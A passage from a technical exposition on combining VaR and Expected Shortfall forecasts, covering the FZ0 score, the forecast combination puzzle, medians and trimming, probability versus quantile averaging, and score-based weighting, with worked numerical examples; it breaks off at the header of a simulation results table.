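Suppose losses follow a standard normal distribution, so that the true volatility is 1. Two forecasters both know that losses are normal but each has the wrong volatility. A forecaster who uses $\sigma$ announces a VaR of $1.96\,\sigma$ and an ES of $2.34\,\sigma$. With $z = 1.96\,\sigma$, and $\Phi$ for the probability that a standard normal value is below a given point, the expected FZ0 score at the 2.5% level is

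$$S(\sigma) = \frac{\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))}{0.0584\,\sigma} + 0.838 + \log(2.338\,\sigma) - 1.$$

The truth, $\sigma = 1$, scores 0.849, and no other forecast does better. The table gives four pairs of forecasters.

| Volatilities used | Expected scores | Mean of the two scores | Volatility implied by the averaged forecasts | Expected score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 1.5275 | 1.116 and 1.116 | 1.116 | 1.139 | 0.885 |
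| 0.75 and 0.85 | 1.116 and 0.925 | 1.020 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 and 1.5275 | 0.856 and 1.116 | 0.986 | 1.239 | 0.936 |
| 1.50 and 2.50 | 1.098 and 1.604 | 1.351 | 2.000 | 1.381 |

Averaging works best for the 0.75 and 1.5275 pair, because the two forecasters' errors are large and in opposite directions, so most of the error cancels. One forecaster's VaR is 1.47, which losses exceed on 7.1% of days instead of the intended 2.5%. The other's is 2.99, which losses exceed on 0.14% of days. The two forecasts score equally badly, but their average has a VaR of 2.23 and comes within 0.036 of the best possible score.

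With 0.75 and 0.85, both forecasters understate the risk. The average still beats the mean of their scores, but it loses clearly to the forecaster who uses 0.85. With 0.95 and 1.5275, the forecasts bracket the truth, but the average loses to the forecaster who uses 0.95, because that forecast is nearly right and the other pulls the average far past the true value. So the average can beat both forecasters on a single day only if their forecasts bracket the truth, and even then it may not.

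Because of the missing convexity, the average of the 1.50 and 2.50 pair scores 1.381, worse than the two forecasters' mean score of 1.351. For normal losses this happens when both forecasts are more than about 40% too high. That is an extreme error, though a method that adapts slowly, such as historical simulation, could make it in the months after a crisis.

Over many days, the average can beat both forecasters or lose to both. Suppose the forecasters who use 0.75 and 0.85 swap values every day. Each then scores 1.020 over time, while the average, which always uses 0.80, scores 1.000. It beats both although every forecast is too low. If the forecasters who use 1.50 and 2.50 swap values every day, each scores 1.351 and the average scores 1.381, so it loses to both. The average is therefore guaranteed to do no worse than the worse model on any single day, but not over a whole evaluation period.

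Equal scores also don't mean that equal weights are best. In the 0.75 and 1.5275 pair, the best combination puts about 68% of the weight on the lower forecast, which gives a volatility of 1. Past scores alone can't determine that weight. Proposition 2 in *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* uses the same two forecasters but mixes their variances instead of their forecasts. When losses are standard normal, the best weight on the higher variance is 0.247. When losses come from a mixture of a calm and a volatile normal distribution, chosen so that the two forecasters still score equally, the best weight is 0.278. A rule based only on the gap between their scores would give the same weight in both cases.

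### Conditions under which averaging fails

Over many days, how much an average can gain depends on what the models' errors have in common. The arithmetic is simplest for squared error. If $M$ forecasts share a bias $b$, and their remaining errors have variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the mean squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

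Averaging does not reduce the shared bias $b$, however many models are in the pool. For example, if returns follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, every GARCH model with normal shocks understates ES by about 17% even with perfect volatility estimates, and so does an average of such models. A pool needs models with different assumptions about the tail for its errors in ES to cancel.

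Correlation limits the gain in the same way. With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging ten models cuts the root mean squared error by about 26%. With $\rho = 0.9$, the cut is about 4.6%, and adding more models could raise it to no more than about 5.1%. Tail-risk models estimate their parameters from the same returns, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated.

A structural break, meaning a lasting change in how the market behaves, can push every model's error in the same direction. When volatility jumps overnight, models that all learn from past prices will forecast too little risk the next day, and so will any average of them. Averaging probably helps more in the following weeks, when fast methods such as EWMA diverge from slow ones such as historical simulation and the true risk is more likely to lie between the forecasts.

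One clearly superior model is a problem for a different reason. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, restates the basic result that Bates and Granger published in 1969: a combination of two forecasts with the best possible weights has a lower mean squared error than either, unless one of them is already the best forecast available. The result says nothing for equal weights. If two unbiased forecasts have typical errors of size 1 and $r$, where $r>1$, the simple average beats the better one only if

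$$r < \sqrt{\rho^2+3}-\rho.$$

When two forecasts have uncorrelated errors, their average beats the better one even if the worse one's errors are up to 73% larger. With a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 30%, and with 0.9 it is only 5%. Averaging closely related models therefore makes sense only if they are almost equally good.

The same condition explains why a very poor model harms a pool. A simple average of five models gives a bad one a fifth of the weight every day, whatever its record. Taylor deliberately included historical simulation in his pool to see this effect, and the simple average suffered more than the weighted combinations. He concluded that "it is unwise to include a poor method in a combination".

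Near-duplicate models can distort an average even when each is reasonably accurate on its own. Suppose nine models are copies of one another and a tenth makes independent errors of the same size. The simple average gives the copies 90% of the weight, and its error variance is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of a single model's. Averaging one copy with the tenth model would reduce it to 0.5. Taylor and Wang's GARCH-heavy pool of 90 may have this problem, and a pool of six methods chosen for diversity gave better forecasts.

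Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, assume that all forecasters' errors have the same variance, that no two are negatively correlated, and that the best weights are not negative. They show that a simple average then loses most when a few forecasts have unrelated errors and the rest are nearly identical "padding". The best combination in that case is a simple average without the padding. In one of their simulations, where only two of eight forecasts should get any weight, the simple average has a mean squared error of 1.735. Weights estimated from 100 observations reduce this to 1.614, and a method that searches for the best subset to average reduces it to 1.530. When seven of the eight should get equal weight, the simple average has an error of 1.156, and the estimated weights do worse, at 1.230.

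### Why different information matters

Errors are more likely to offset one another when models use different data. Wallis works through an example from Granger in which each of $N$ forecasters sees one public signal and one private signal and combines them as well as possible. If every signal has an error variance of 1, each forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.5. With five forecasters, the simple average has a mean squared error of 0.30, while someone who saw all six signals could reach 0.17.

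The simple average falls short because it counts the public signal five times. Every forecaster gives that signal half the weight, so the average does too, and the signal's error never cancels. More forecasters can't solve this. As their number grows, the average's error approaches 0.25, while the best forecast's error approaches zero. Granger's remedy is to give a negative weight to a forecast based only on the public signal.

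In a tail-risk pool, the daily closing return is like a public signal, because nearly every method uses it. The daily range and the realised variance are closer to private signals. If the analogy holds, a simple average of many return-based models and a few range-based ones gives too much weight to closing prices, and adding a model with a new source of data should help more than adding another GARCH variant.

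### The mean, the median and an outlying forecast

Estimation sometimes goes badly wrong for a single model, as it did for Student-t GARCH on some of the shares Danielsson and colleagues studied. Suppose five models forecast volatilities of 0.80, 0.90, 1.05, 1.15 and 4.00 when the truth is 1. The mean is 1.58 and has an expected FZ0 score of 1.148. The median is 1.05 and scores 0.855, close to the best possible 0.849. If the failed model had forecast 8.00 instead, the mean would be 2.38 and the median would still be 1.05. The median would stay within the range of the sound forecasts even if two of the five models failed in this way.

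The median is a poor choice when the outlier is right. Suppose volatility doubles to 2.0 and one of the five models, say one that uses intraday prices, forecasts 2.0 while the others still forecast 1.0. The median is 1.0 and scores 3.65. The mean is 1.2 and scores 2.55, which is much better but still far from the best possible score of 1.54. So the median protects against a faulty model, but it also ignores accurate forecasts when only a minority of models produce them. Which matters more depends on whether outlying forecasts usually come from failed estimates or from better data.

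The convexity guarantee also doesn't extend to the median. With VaR forecasts of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and a loss of 2.5, the quantile scores at the 2.5% level are 0.975, 0.975 and zero, which average 0.65. The median forecast of 1.5 scores 0.975, while the mean forecast of 1.83 scores 0.65. A median lies within the range of the forecasts, so it can't score worse than the worst of them on a given day, but it can score worse than the average of their scores.

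With two forecasts, the mean and the median are the same. The difference between them matters only in larger pools, which may be why Taylor and Wang knew of no earlier use of the median for combining VaR and ES forecasts.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In forecasting the mean, weights estimated from past performance have often failed to improve on a simple average, even though a superior model, a poor member or a group of duplicates can spoil that average. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) quotes their description of it as the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones in practice.

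Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. The best weights depend on the variances and correlations of the forecast errors, which are hard to estimate from a short record. Suppose two forecasts have error standard deviations of 1 and 1.02 and a correlation of 0.9. The best weight on the better forecast is 0.60, which lowers the error variance by only 0.2% compared with equal weights. With 30 past observations, the estimate of that weight has a standard error of about 0.40, so it could easily come out at 0.2 or 1.0.

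Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out what this costs. If the estimated weight $w$ is independent of the two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the variance of the combination increases by

$$\mathrm{var}(w)\,\mathrm{var}(y_1-y_2).$$

In the example, estimating the weight raises the error variance by about 3.3%, many times the 0.2% that the best weight would save. Equal weights avoid this increase because they are not estimated. If the estimated weight and the forecasts are related, which is likely when both come from the same data, the combination can also be biased even though each forecast is unbiased. A combination with estimated "optimal" weights may then do worse than one of the original forecasts.

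In their simulations, they forecast an artificial time series with two simple models, estimated the weight from 30 observations, and repeated this a million times for each setting. Where equal weights were close to ideal, the estimated optimal weights gave a variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did. Where one model was much better than the other, the estimated weights gave a variance up to 15.6% lower.

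Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations between errors and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. This rule requires less estimation, so it gives up a little of the possible gain but avoids most of the loss from estimation error. In the simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, it was at most about 1% worse than equal weights where those were nearly ideal, and up to 14.3% better where they were not.

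Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gains from the best weights are small enough for the error to cancel them. Elliott and Liao examined the size of these gains by drawing error correlations at random, under the restrictions described above, and found that the best weights usually beat equal weights by less than 5%. Estimating weights that sum to one for $m$ forecasts from $T$ observations raises the mean squared error by a fraction of about $(m-1)/T$, even under ideal conditions. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, this increase is 6%, which is larger than nearly all the gains. With 200 observations it is 3%, which is still larger than about 90% of them.

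Elliott and Liao drew their restrictions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of predictions for the US economy. For real GDP, the forecasters' errors had similar variances and strong positive correlations. Elliott and Liao also formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted the same 40 or more quarters. On new data, equal weights beat estimated weights in about half the groups, so neither method was reliably better in this survey. Tail-risk models may be less alike than professional forecasters, in which case the possible gains would be larger.

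Changing conditions make the problem worse. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists structural breaks among the puzzle's causes, because weights that suited the past may not suit the future. In *When to choose the simple average in forecast combination*, Blanc and Setzer (2016) give a rule for choosing between the simple average and estimated weights, based on the size of the training sample and how much the error variances and correlations change. In their own data, this rule beat every other strategy they considered. Their later paper describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, since equal weights are usually somewhat wrong but fixed, while estimated weights are right on average but unstable. This suggests that, as a compromise, a forecaster could estimate the weights and then move them part of the way back towards equality.

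Other researchers doubt that errors in the weights matter so much. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) found that, in large samples, estimating the weights has no first-order effect on accuracy, while estimating the models does. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two combinations of the same models must have surprisingly different weights before a standard test can tell them apart, because the noise in the models easily hides the effect of the weights.

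These findings are compatible with the earlier explanation. The expected score is almost flat near the best weights, so a small error in the weights worsens it only slightly, and this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The loss matters when the sample is short or the pool is large. The later papers do imply, though, that a study finding no significant difference between a simple average and an estimated combination may have had little chance of finding one.

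### From squared error to tail risk

Almost all of this work concerns squared error, and it should be applied to VaR and ES with care, partly because weights for tail forecasts are harder to estimate. For normal losses with constant volatility, the standard large-sample formula for quantile regression implies that estimating weights on $m$ methods from $T$ past forecasts raises the expected quantile score of a 2.5% VaR by a proportion of about $3.6\,(m-1)/T$. This is 3.6 times the proportional increase for squared error, because only the few losses near or beyond the VaR carry much information about it. With 1,800 past forecasts, the increase is about 1% for a pool of six methods and 18% for a pool of 90. Forecasters can reduce it by ruling out negative weights or penalising extreme ones. Even so, the case for simple rules looks stronger for a large tail-risk pool than the squared-error formula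 suggests.

The other reason, the asymmetry of the score, can work for or against the average. *Optimal Forecast Combination Under General Loss Functions and Forecast Error Distributions* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2004) shows that familiar results, including the good record of equal weights, can be overturned when the score penalises errors in one direction more heavily and the errors are skewed. The best weights can then be far from those for squared error. Tail-risk scores are strongly asymmetric, which affects even how forecasts rank. In the worked example, a volatility forecast that is 25% too low scores the same as one that is 53% too high. Squared error would rate the low forecast much better, with 0.06 against 0.28.

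Taylor concluded that evidence from forecasting the mean may not apply to VaR and ES, so the choice between equal and estimated weights has to be tested directly on tail-risk forecasts.

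## Rules for combining forecasts, from the simple average to estimated weights

A combination rule turns several pairs of VaR and ES forecasts into one pair. Some rules use only the day's forecasts, while others also use the methods' past scores. Five invented forecasts at the 2.5% level, in per cent of a portfolio's value, show how the rules differ.

| Method | VaR | ES | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
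| A | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 2.20 | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| D | 2.40 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| E | 5.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 |

Method E is the outlier. Its estimation may have failed, or it may use better data than the others. The rules that need no record of the methods' accuracy give these results:

| Rule | Combined VaR | Combined ES |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 2.68 | 3.58 |
| Median | 2.20 | 2.80 |
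| Mode | 2.10 | 2.75 |
| Trimmed mean, one forecast dropped at each end | 2.20 | 2.90 |
| Trimmed mean, mildest forecast dropped | 2.90 | 3.93 |
| Deepest pair | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| Probability averaging | 2.64 | 4.18 |

The same five pairs give an ES anywhere from 2.75 to 4.18, depending on the rule.

### Averages, medians and trimming

The simple average takes the mean of the VaR forecasts and the mean of the ES forecasts. Method E alone raises the average VaR from 2.10 to 2.68, which is higher than any of the other four forecasts.

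The median combination takes the middle VaR, from method C, and the middle ES, from method B. The resulting pair belongs to neither method.

The mode is the value around which the forecasts cluster most densely. Taylor and Wang find it by placing a small bell curve on each forecast, adding the curves together and taking the highest point. They find one mode for the VaR forecasts and another for the spacings, then add the two to get the ES. The result depends on the width of the bell curves. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the modal spacing is 0.65 and the ES is 2.75. With 0.1, the modal spacing is about 0.80, the value that B and D share, and the ES is 2.90. Taylor and Wang chose the widths that gave the best past joint scores, which makes their version less simple than it sounds.

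A symmetric trimmed mean drops the $N$ smallest and $N$ largest VaR forecasts, averages the rest, and does the same for ES. With $N=0$ it is the simple average, and as $N$ grows it approaches the median. An asymmetric version drops only the $N$ smallest forecasts of each measure. It suits a pool whose forecasts are generally too low, but it gives an outlier like E more influence. In this version, $N=3$ leaves only two values of each measure, and the combined VaR and ES rise to 3.70 and 5.10.

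The forecaster also has to choose $N$. Wang and Cheng (2022), who combined 15 methods, set it to 5. Taylor and Wang re-estimated it every day from past joint scores. For the FTSE 100, the best number of mild forecasts to drop rose over time, which suggests that the pool increasingly understated risk.

### The deepest pair

Taking separate medians of the VaR and ES forecasts can pair one method's VaR with another method's ES. Taylor and Wang avoid this by treating each method's pair of forecasts as a point on a chart and choosing the point with the greatest halfspace depth. A point's halfspace depth is the smallest share of points lying on or to one side of a line through it, across all such lines.

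Method D lies inside the outline formed by the other four points, so every line through it has at least one other point on each side, and its depth is two-fifths. Each of the others is a corner of the outline and has a depth of one-fifth, so the deepest pair is D's forecast. A point's simplicial depth, an alternative measure, is the share of all triangles drawn between the points that contain it. D is in eight of the ten triangles and each other method is in six, so D is also the deepest by this measure.

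The deepest pair is always one of the individual methods' forecasts. With only five points, though, depth is a crude measure, and in this example it selects the second most severe forecast instead of a central one.

### Averaging probabilities instead of forecasts

A simple average of VaR forecasts fixes a probability and averages the losses that the methods attach to it. Probability averaging fixes a loss $x$ and averages the probabilities that the methods give to a larger loss:

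$$P(L>x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}P_i(L>x).$$

The forecaster then reads the VaR and ES off the averaged distribution. On a chart of the distributions with losses on the horizontal axis, this method is vertical averaging, and quantile averaging is horizontal. The survey article *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that researchers also call quantile averaging Vincentization, after a 1912 paper by Vincent.

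The ES at level $\alpha$ is the average of the VaRs at all probability levels below $\alpha$. Averaging the methods' quantiles at every level therefore gives an ES equal to the average of their ES forecasts. So the simple average of VaR and ES forecasts gives the same VaR and ES as quantile averaging, even when the forecaster doesn't specify a full distribution.

Probability averaging needs the full tail. For the five invented methods, suppose that each tail is exponential:

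$$P_i(L>x)=\alpha\,e^{-(x-\mathrm{VaR}_i)/s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the spacing. This tail reproduces each method's VaR and ES exactly. At a loss of 2.64, the methods give probabilities of 0.31%, 1.13%, 1.05%, 1.86% and 8.15% to anything worse. These average 2.5%, so the pooled VaR is 2.64. The pooled ES is 4.18, much higher than the simple average of 3.58, because E's long tail provides most of the losses beyond the pooled VaR.

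The same happens with the two forecasters from the previous section, who believe losses are normally distributed with volatilities of 0.75 and about 1.53. The simple average gives a VaR of 2.23 and an ES of 2.66, while averaging their probabilities gives a VaR of about 2.52 and an ES of 3.15.

Which average is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If the true volatility is 1, the simple average has a better expected FZ0 score (0.885) than the probability average (0.971). If instead calm and turbulent days are equally common, have these two volatilities and can't be told apart in advance, the probability average is exactly right. Losses then exceed the simple average's VaR on 3.7% of days instead of 2.5%.

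### Why the pooled ES is never below the average ES

The pooled ES can't be lower than the simple average of the ES forecasts, whatever the distributions. The proof starts from a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived for choosing portfolios:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\min_c\left\{c+\frac{E[\max(L-c,0)]}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

The minimum occurs when the threshold $c$ is the VaR. For any fixed $c$, the expression in braces is linear in the distribution, so its value under the pooled distribution is the average of its values under the methods' distributions. Writing $E_i$ for an expected value under method $i$'s distribution,

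$$\mathrm{ES}_{\text{pooled}}=\min_c\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left\{c+\frac{E_i[\max(L-c,0)]}{\alpha}\right\}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{ES}_i.$$

The left side uses one threshold for all the methods, while the right side uses each method's own best threshold, which makes each term as small as it can be. The two sides are equal if all the methods have the same VaR. In *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, Tselishchev (2019) gives a longer proof that doesn't use this formula and credits Pertaia and Uryasev with an earlier one that does.

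The guarantee covers ES but not VaR. In the five-method example, the pooled VaR is slightly lower than the simple average, at 2.64 against 2.68, although Taylor and Wang expected probability averaging to make both the VaR and ES forecasts more severe.

### The case for each kind of averaging

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give distributions with the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives a lower variance. For forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, averaging quantiles did better, both when the probability average was too narrow and when it was too wide.

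Results from other applications conflict. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, list some studies of electricity prices that favour averaging probabilities and others that favour averaging quantiles, a study of wave heights that found little difference, and collections of expert judgements in which averaging probabilities was clearly more accurate. The results probably conflict because the individual forecasts differ in quality. If each forecast has about the right spread, averaging probabilities makes the combination too wide. If the forecasts are too narrow, averaging quantiles can leave the combination too narrow.

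The choice between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities matters most far out in the tail. As *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains, quantile averaging keeps the shape of a family of distributions, so an average of normals is always normal, while probability averaging keeps the heaviest tail in the pool. For example, when a normal distribution is averaged with a Student-t that has four degrees of freedom, probability averaging makes the chance of a very extreme loss half what the Student-t alone implies. Quantile averaging makes it one-sixteenth, because halving a quantile in a tail that falls with the fourth power of the loss divides the probability by $2^4$.

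Taylor and Meng propose a compromise, averaging along a sloping line between the horizontal and the vertical. The line's angle is a single parameter that can be chosen using past scores. They tested this on Covid deaths, macroeconomic surveys and electricity prices, but not on financial losses.

Hora and colleagues showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the probabilities gives the same distribution as taking the median of the quantiles. The ES of that distribution differs slightly from the median of the individual ES forecasts. With the five exponential tails, the distribution's ES is 2.85 and the median ES forecast is 2.80.

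Many tail-risk methods don't produce a distribution. In Taylor and Wang's pool, only 23 of the 90 methods did. For each of the other 67, they searched a grid of six million skewed Student-t distributions for one whose VaR and ES matched the method's forecasts. Two numbers can't determine the distribution's three parameters (scale, skewness and tail thickness), so Taylor and Wang chose the least skewed of the close matches. The combined forecast therefore depends partly on a shape that the original method didn't specify.

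### Weights from quantile regression

Once the methods have a forecasting record, the forecaster can weight them by it. Taylor traces the idea of combining quantile forecasts by quantile regression to Granger in 1989. The combined VaR is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_c=b_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}b_i\,\mathrm{VaR}_i,$$

with the coefficients that give the lowest average quantile score over past days. That makes 91 coefficients for a pool of 90. Because the quantile score is convex, the calculation is a standard one with no false minima.

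Taylor and Bunn (1998), in *Combining forecast quantiles using quantile regression*, showed that dropping the constant $b_0$ and making the weights sum to one can produce a biased combination even when every component forecast is unbiased. For example, suppose losses are standard normal and two forecasters alternate between VaRs of 1.67 and 2.81, on opposite days. Losses exceed each forecaster's VaR on 2.5% of days, but the average of the two forecasts is always 2.24, which losses exceed on only 1.3% of days. Including a constant in the regression would correct this, because losses then exceed the fitted VaR on almost exactly the right share of the days used for estimation. If they did not, moving the constant would lower the score.

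Jeon and Taylor (2013) later added the volatility implied by option prices to the regression as a predictor, and Bayer (2018) penalised large coefficients. Quantile regression combines only VaR forecasts, so estimating weights for ES as well requires a joint score for the two.

### Relative score combining

Taylor's relative score combining gives every method one weight, which applies to both its VaR and its ES:

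$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-\lambda S_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(-\lambda S_k)}.$$

Here $S_i$ is method $i$'s total joint score over the estimation window, and lower is better. Only the tuning parameter $\lambda$ has to be estimated, whatever the size of the pool. When $\lambda$ is zero, the rule gives the simple average. When $\lambda$ is very high, it puts all the weight on the method with the best record, which makes it the same as dynamic selection.

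The next table gives the five methods invented average scores over the past 1,000 days and shows the weights for three values of $\lambda$.

| | Average past score | Weight, λ = 0.001 | Weight, λ = 0.01 | Weight, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 20.8% | 18.5% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.90 | 21.8% | 30.6% | 70.2% |
| C | 0.91 | 21.6% | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| D | 0.93 | 21.2% | 22.7% | 3.5% |
| E | 1.30 | 14.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
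| Combined VaR | | 2.53 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Combined ES | | 3.35 | 2.78 | 2.79 |

At the middle value of $\lambda$, the outlier gets almost no weight and the four good methods keep similar weights. At the highest value, B gets 70% of the weight because its average score is 0.01 better than C's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The formula uses total scores, so the effect of a small average advantage grows with the length of the window, and a $\lambda$ that suits 1,000 days would be too high for 2,000.

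Each day, Taylor tried 10,000 values of $\lambda$ and kept the one whose combined forecasts had the best joint score over the estimation window. Adding the same constant to every method's score doesn't change the weights, unlike with skill scores. FZ0 and the AL score therefore give identical weights, and the units of returns don't matter.

The weights depend on each method's own record, not on how its errors relate to those of the other methods. Adding a second copy of B to the pool would raise B's total weight at $\lambda=0.01$ from 31% to 47%. A group of similar GARCH models gains weight in the same way.

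### Keeping the ES above the VaR

A combined ES below the combined VaR would make no sense. This can't happen when both measures use the same set of non-negative weights, because the combined gap between ES and VaR is then a weighted sum of the individual forecasts' gaps, which are all positive.

Taking the medians of VaR and ES separately also keeps the combined VaR from exceeding the combined ES. With five methods, the median ES is the third smallest. Each method's VaR is no higher than its own ES, so the three methods with the smallest ES forecasts all have VaRs at or below the median ES. The median VaR must therefore be at or below it too. The same argument works for every rank, and so for any trimmed mean that drops the same ranks from both lists.

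Other trimming rules can produce an ES below the VaR, which is impossible. Taylor and Wang's "exterior" trimmed mean drops the mildest VaR forecasts and the most severe ES forecasts, which narrows the gap between the two measures. Dropping one of each from the five methods gives a VaR of 2.90 and an ES of 2.73.

Separately estimated weights can fail even without an outlier. If the past data favoured D for VaR and A for ES, the combination would have a VaR of 2.40 and an ES of 2.20, but ES can't be smaller than VaR. Separate weights for several quantiles can cause the same problem, because the combined quantiles may cross. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* describes sorting the forecasts into the right order and proves that this never worsens their total quantile score. That result is for quantiles and doesn't extend to a VaR and ES pair.

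Taylor's solution is to combine VaR forecasts and spacings instead. If D gets all the weight for VaR and A gets all the weight for the spacing, the combined ES is 2.40 + 0.40 = 2.80. It can't fall below the VaR, because no spacing is negative.

### Minimum score combining

Minimum score combining uses this device to give each method two weights, since a method can be good at forecasting VaR and poor at forecasting how far losses go beyond it:

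$$\mathrm{VaR}_c=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i^{Q}\,\mathrm{VaR}_i,\qquad \mathrm{ES}_c=\mathrm{VaR}_c+\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i^{S}\,(\mathrm{ES}_i-\mathrm{VaR}_i).$$

The weights in each set are non-negative and sum to one. The forecaster estimates both sets together by minimising the joint score over past days. Suppose the estimated VaR weights were 50% each on B and D, and the spacing weights were 75% on C and 25% on E. The combined VaR would be 2.20, the spacing 0.875 and the ES 3.08. Method E would then not affect VaR but would still widen the spacing between VaR and ES.

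Taylor and Wang's estimates for the FTSE 100 showed a similar pattern. Simple methods such as historical simulation got more weight than under relative score combining, and their weights were especially high for the spacing. These methods may forecast the shape of the tail better than its level, but the estimates are too noisy to be sure.

Combining $M$ methods involves $2(M-1)$ free weights, because the last weight in each set follows from the others. Five methods have 8 free weights and 90 methods have 178. In an 1,800-day window, a pool of 90 methods has about four weights to estimate for every expected exceedance.

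Finding the weights is also harder than in quantile regression. The joint score is not convex in the forecasts, so an optimiser can stop at a local optimum. Amendola and colleagues warn that the result can depend on the starting values. To reduce this risk, Taylor drew 100,000 random sets of weights for each estimation and added the previous day's solution. He then ran an optimiser from each of the ten best candidates and kept the best result.

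Even so, the spacing weights for the FTSE 100 at the 5% level were volatile from day to day, while the minimised score changed smoothly. Taylor took the smooth score as reassurance that the optimiser was working. Many different sets of weights probably score almost equally well, so small changes in the data can move the best set a long way. The results were similar when Taylor forced the VaR and spacing weights to be equal, which halved the number of parameters.

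Taylor and Wang tried a variant that combines the ratio of ES to VaR instead of the spacing. The combined ES is the combined VaR multiplied by a weighted average of the ratios. Because the ratios are never below one, the combined ES is still at least as extreme as the combined VaR. The variant has as many weights as the original.

### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A forecaster can keep all the weights but discourage extreme ones. Taylor and Wang add a ridge penalty to the average joint score $\bar S$ and minimise

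$$\bar S+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{M}(w_i^{Q})^2+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{M}(w_i^{S})^2.$$

In ordinary regression, a ridge penalty pulls coefficients towards zero. Here the weights must sum to one, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. For five methods, that sum is 0.2 with equal weights and 1 when a single method gets all the weight. The penalty therefore pulls the combination towards the simple average. A lasso penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, would have no effect because the weights add up to one.

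If the penalty moved both sets of weights in the earlier example halfway towards equality, the VaR would rise from 2.20 to 2.44 and the ES from 3.08 to 3.33. The outlier would again get 10% of the VaR weight, so shrinkage works best in a pool without bad methods.

The forecaster must also choose the two penalties. Taylor and Wang estimated the weights on the first 75% of the window and chose the penalties that scored best on the remaining 25%. With a window of 1,800 days, that leaves 450 days, which should contain only about 11 exceedances, so the chosen penalties are likely to be noisy too.

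Happersberger (2021) also used penalties when combining VaR and ES forecasts, but did not require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Taylor and Wang kept those restrictions and combined the spacings between VaR and ES, so that the combined ES could not be less extreme than the combined VaR.

### Averaging only the methods that survive a test

Removing poor methods before combining also limits the damage they do. Amendola and colleagues run the model confidence set procedure on a rolling window of past FZ0 scores and combine only the methods that remain. If the procedure removed method E, the simple average of the other four would have a VaR of 2.10 and an ES of 2.73. Samuels and Sekkel (2017) had earlier used the procedure to choose which US macroeconomic forecasts to combine.

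Amendola and colleagues combine the surviving methods in three ways: a simple average, relative score weights and minimum score weights. The simple average has no weights to estimate. With minimum score weights, cutting a pool of 32 methods to six would reduce the number of free weights from 62 to 10.

They also run each version with a second score that gives more weight to recent days, which makes six rules in all. The weighted score is

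$$\mathrm{WFZ0}_t=0.06\,\mathrm{FZ0}_t+0.94\,\mathrm{WFZ0}_{t-1}.$$

The last 100 days account for more than 99% of this average. That lets the combination drop a method soon after it starts to fail. But 100 days should contain only two or three exceedances at the 2.5% level and one at the 1% level, so a single large loss could determine which methods look good.

The simpler FZ0 version has the opposite weakness. Because the procedure seldom separates good methods from one another, it will keep most methods in a pool that has no clearly bad member, and the result will be close to the simple average of the whole pool.

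## Controlled tests: simulated returns, and learned against equal weights

Nobody knows the true model behind real returns, so it is hard to tell why a combination did well or badly on them. Taylor therefore also tested his combining rules on simulated returns from three markets he designed. He generated one series of 6,000 days for each market and followed the same procedure as for the stock indices, comparing the methods on the last 2,000 days. The pool consisted of historical simulation, GJR-GARCH with Student-t shocks, CARE and CAViaR. He left out HAR-Range because it needs intraday prices.

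### Three artificial markets

In the GJR-GARCH market, returns follow a GJR-GARCH model with Student-t shocks, and the model's parameters are averages of Taylor's estimates for the FTSE 100. One method in the pool therefore uses the same equations and only has to estimate their parameters.

The alternating market has the same volatility equation, but its shocks alternate between a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a gamma distribution skewed towards gains. A gamma shock can't produce a loss of more than 1.41 standard deviations, and the true 1% VaR on those days is only 1.31 times the day's volatility. On the Student-t days it is at least twice as high. The true VaR therefore rises sharply one day and falls sharply the next, and no method in the pool allows for this.

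In the CAViaR market, the 15% VaR follows an asymmetric CAViaR equation, and the shocks rotate through three distributions. The pool's CAViaR method uses the same type of equation, which should help it, but does not account for the rotation.

The table gives skill scores at the 1% level, with historical simulation as the benchmark. In each cell, the first number is for VaR alone (quantile score) and the second is for VaR and ES together (AL score).

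| Method | GJR-GARCH market | Alternating market | CAViaR market |
|---|---|---|---|
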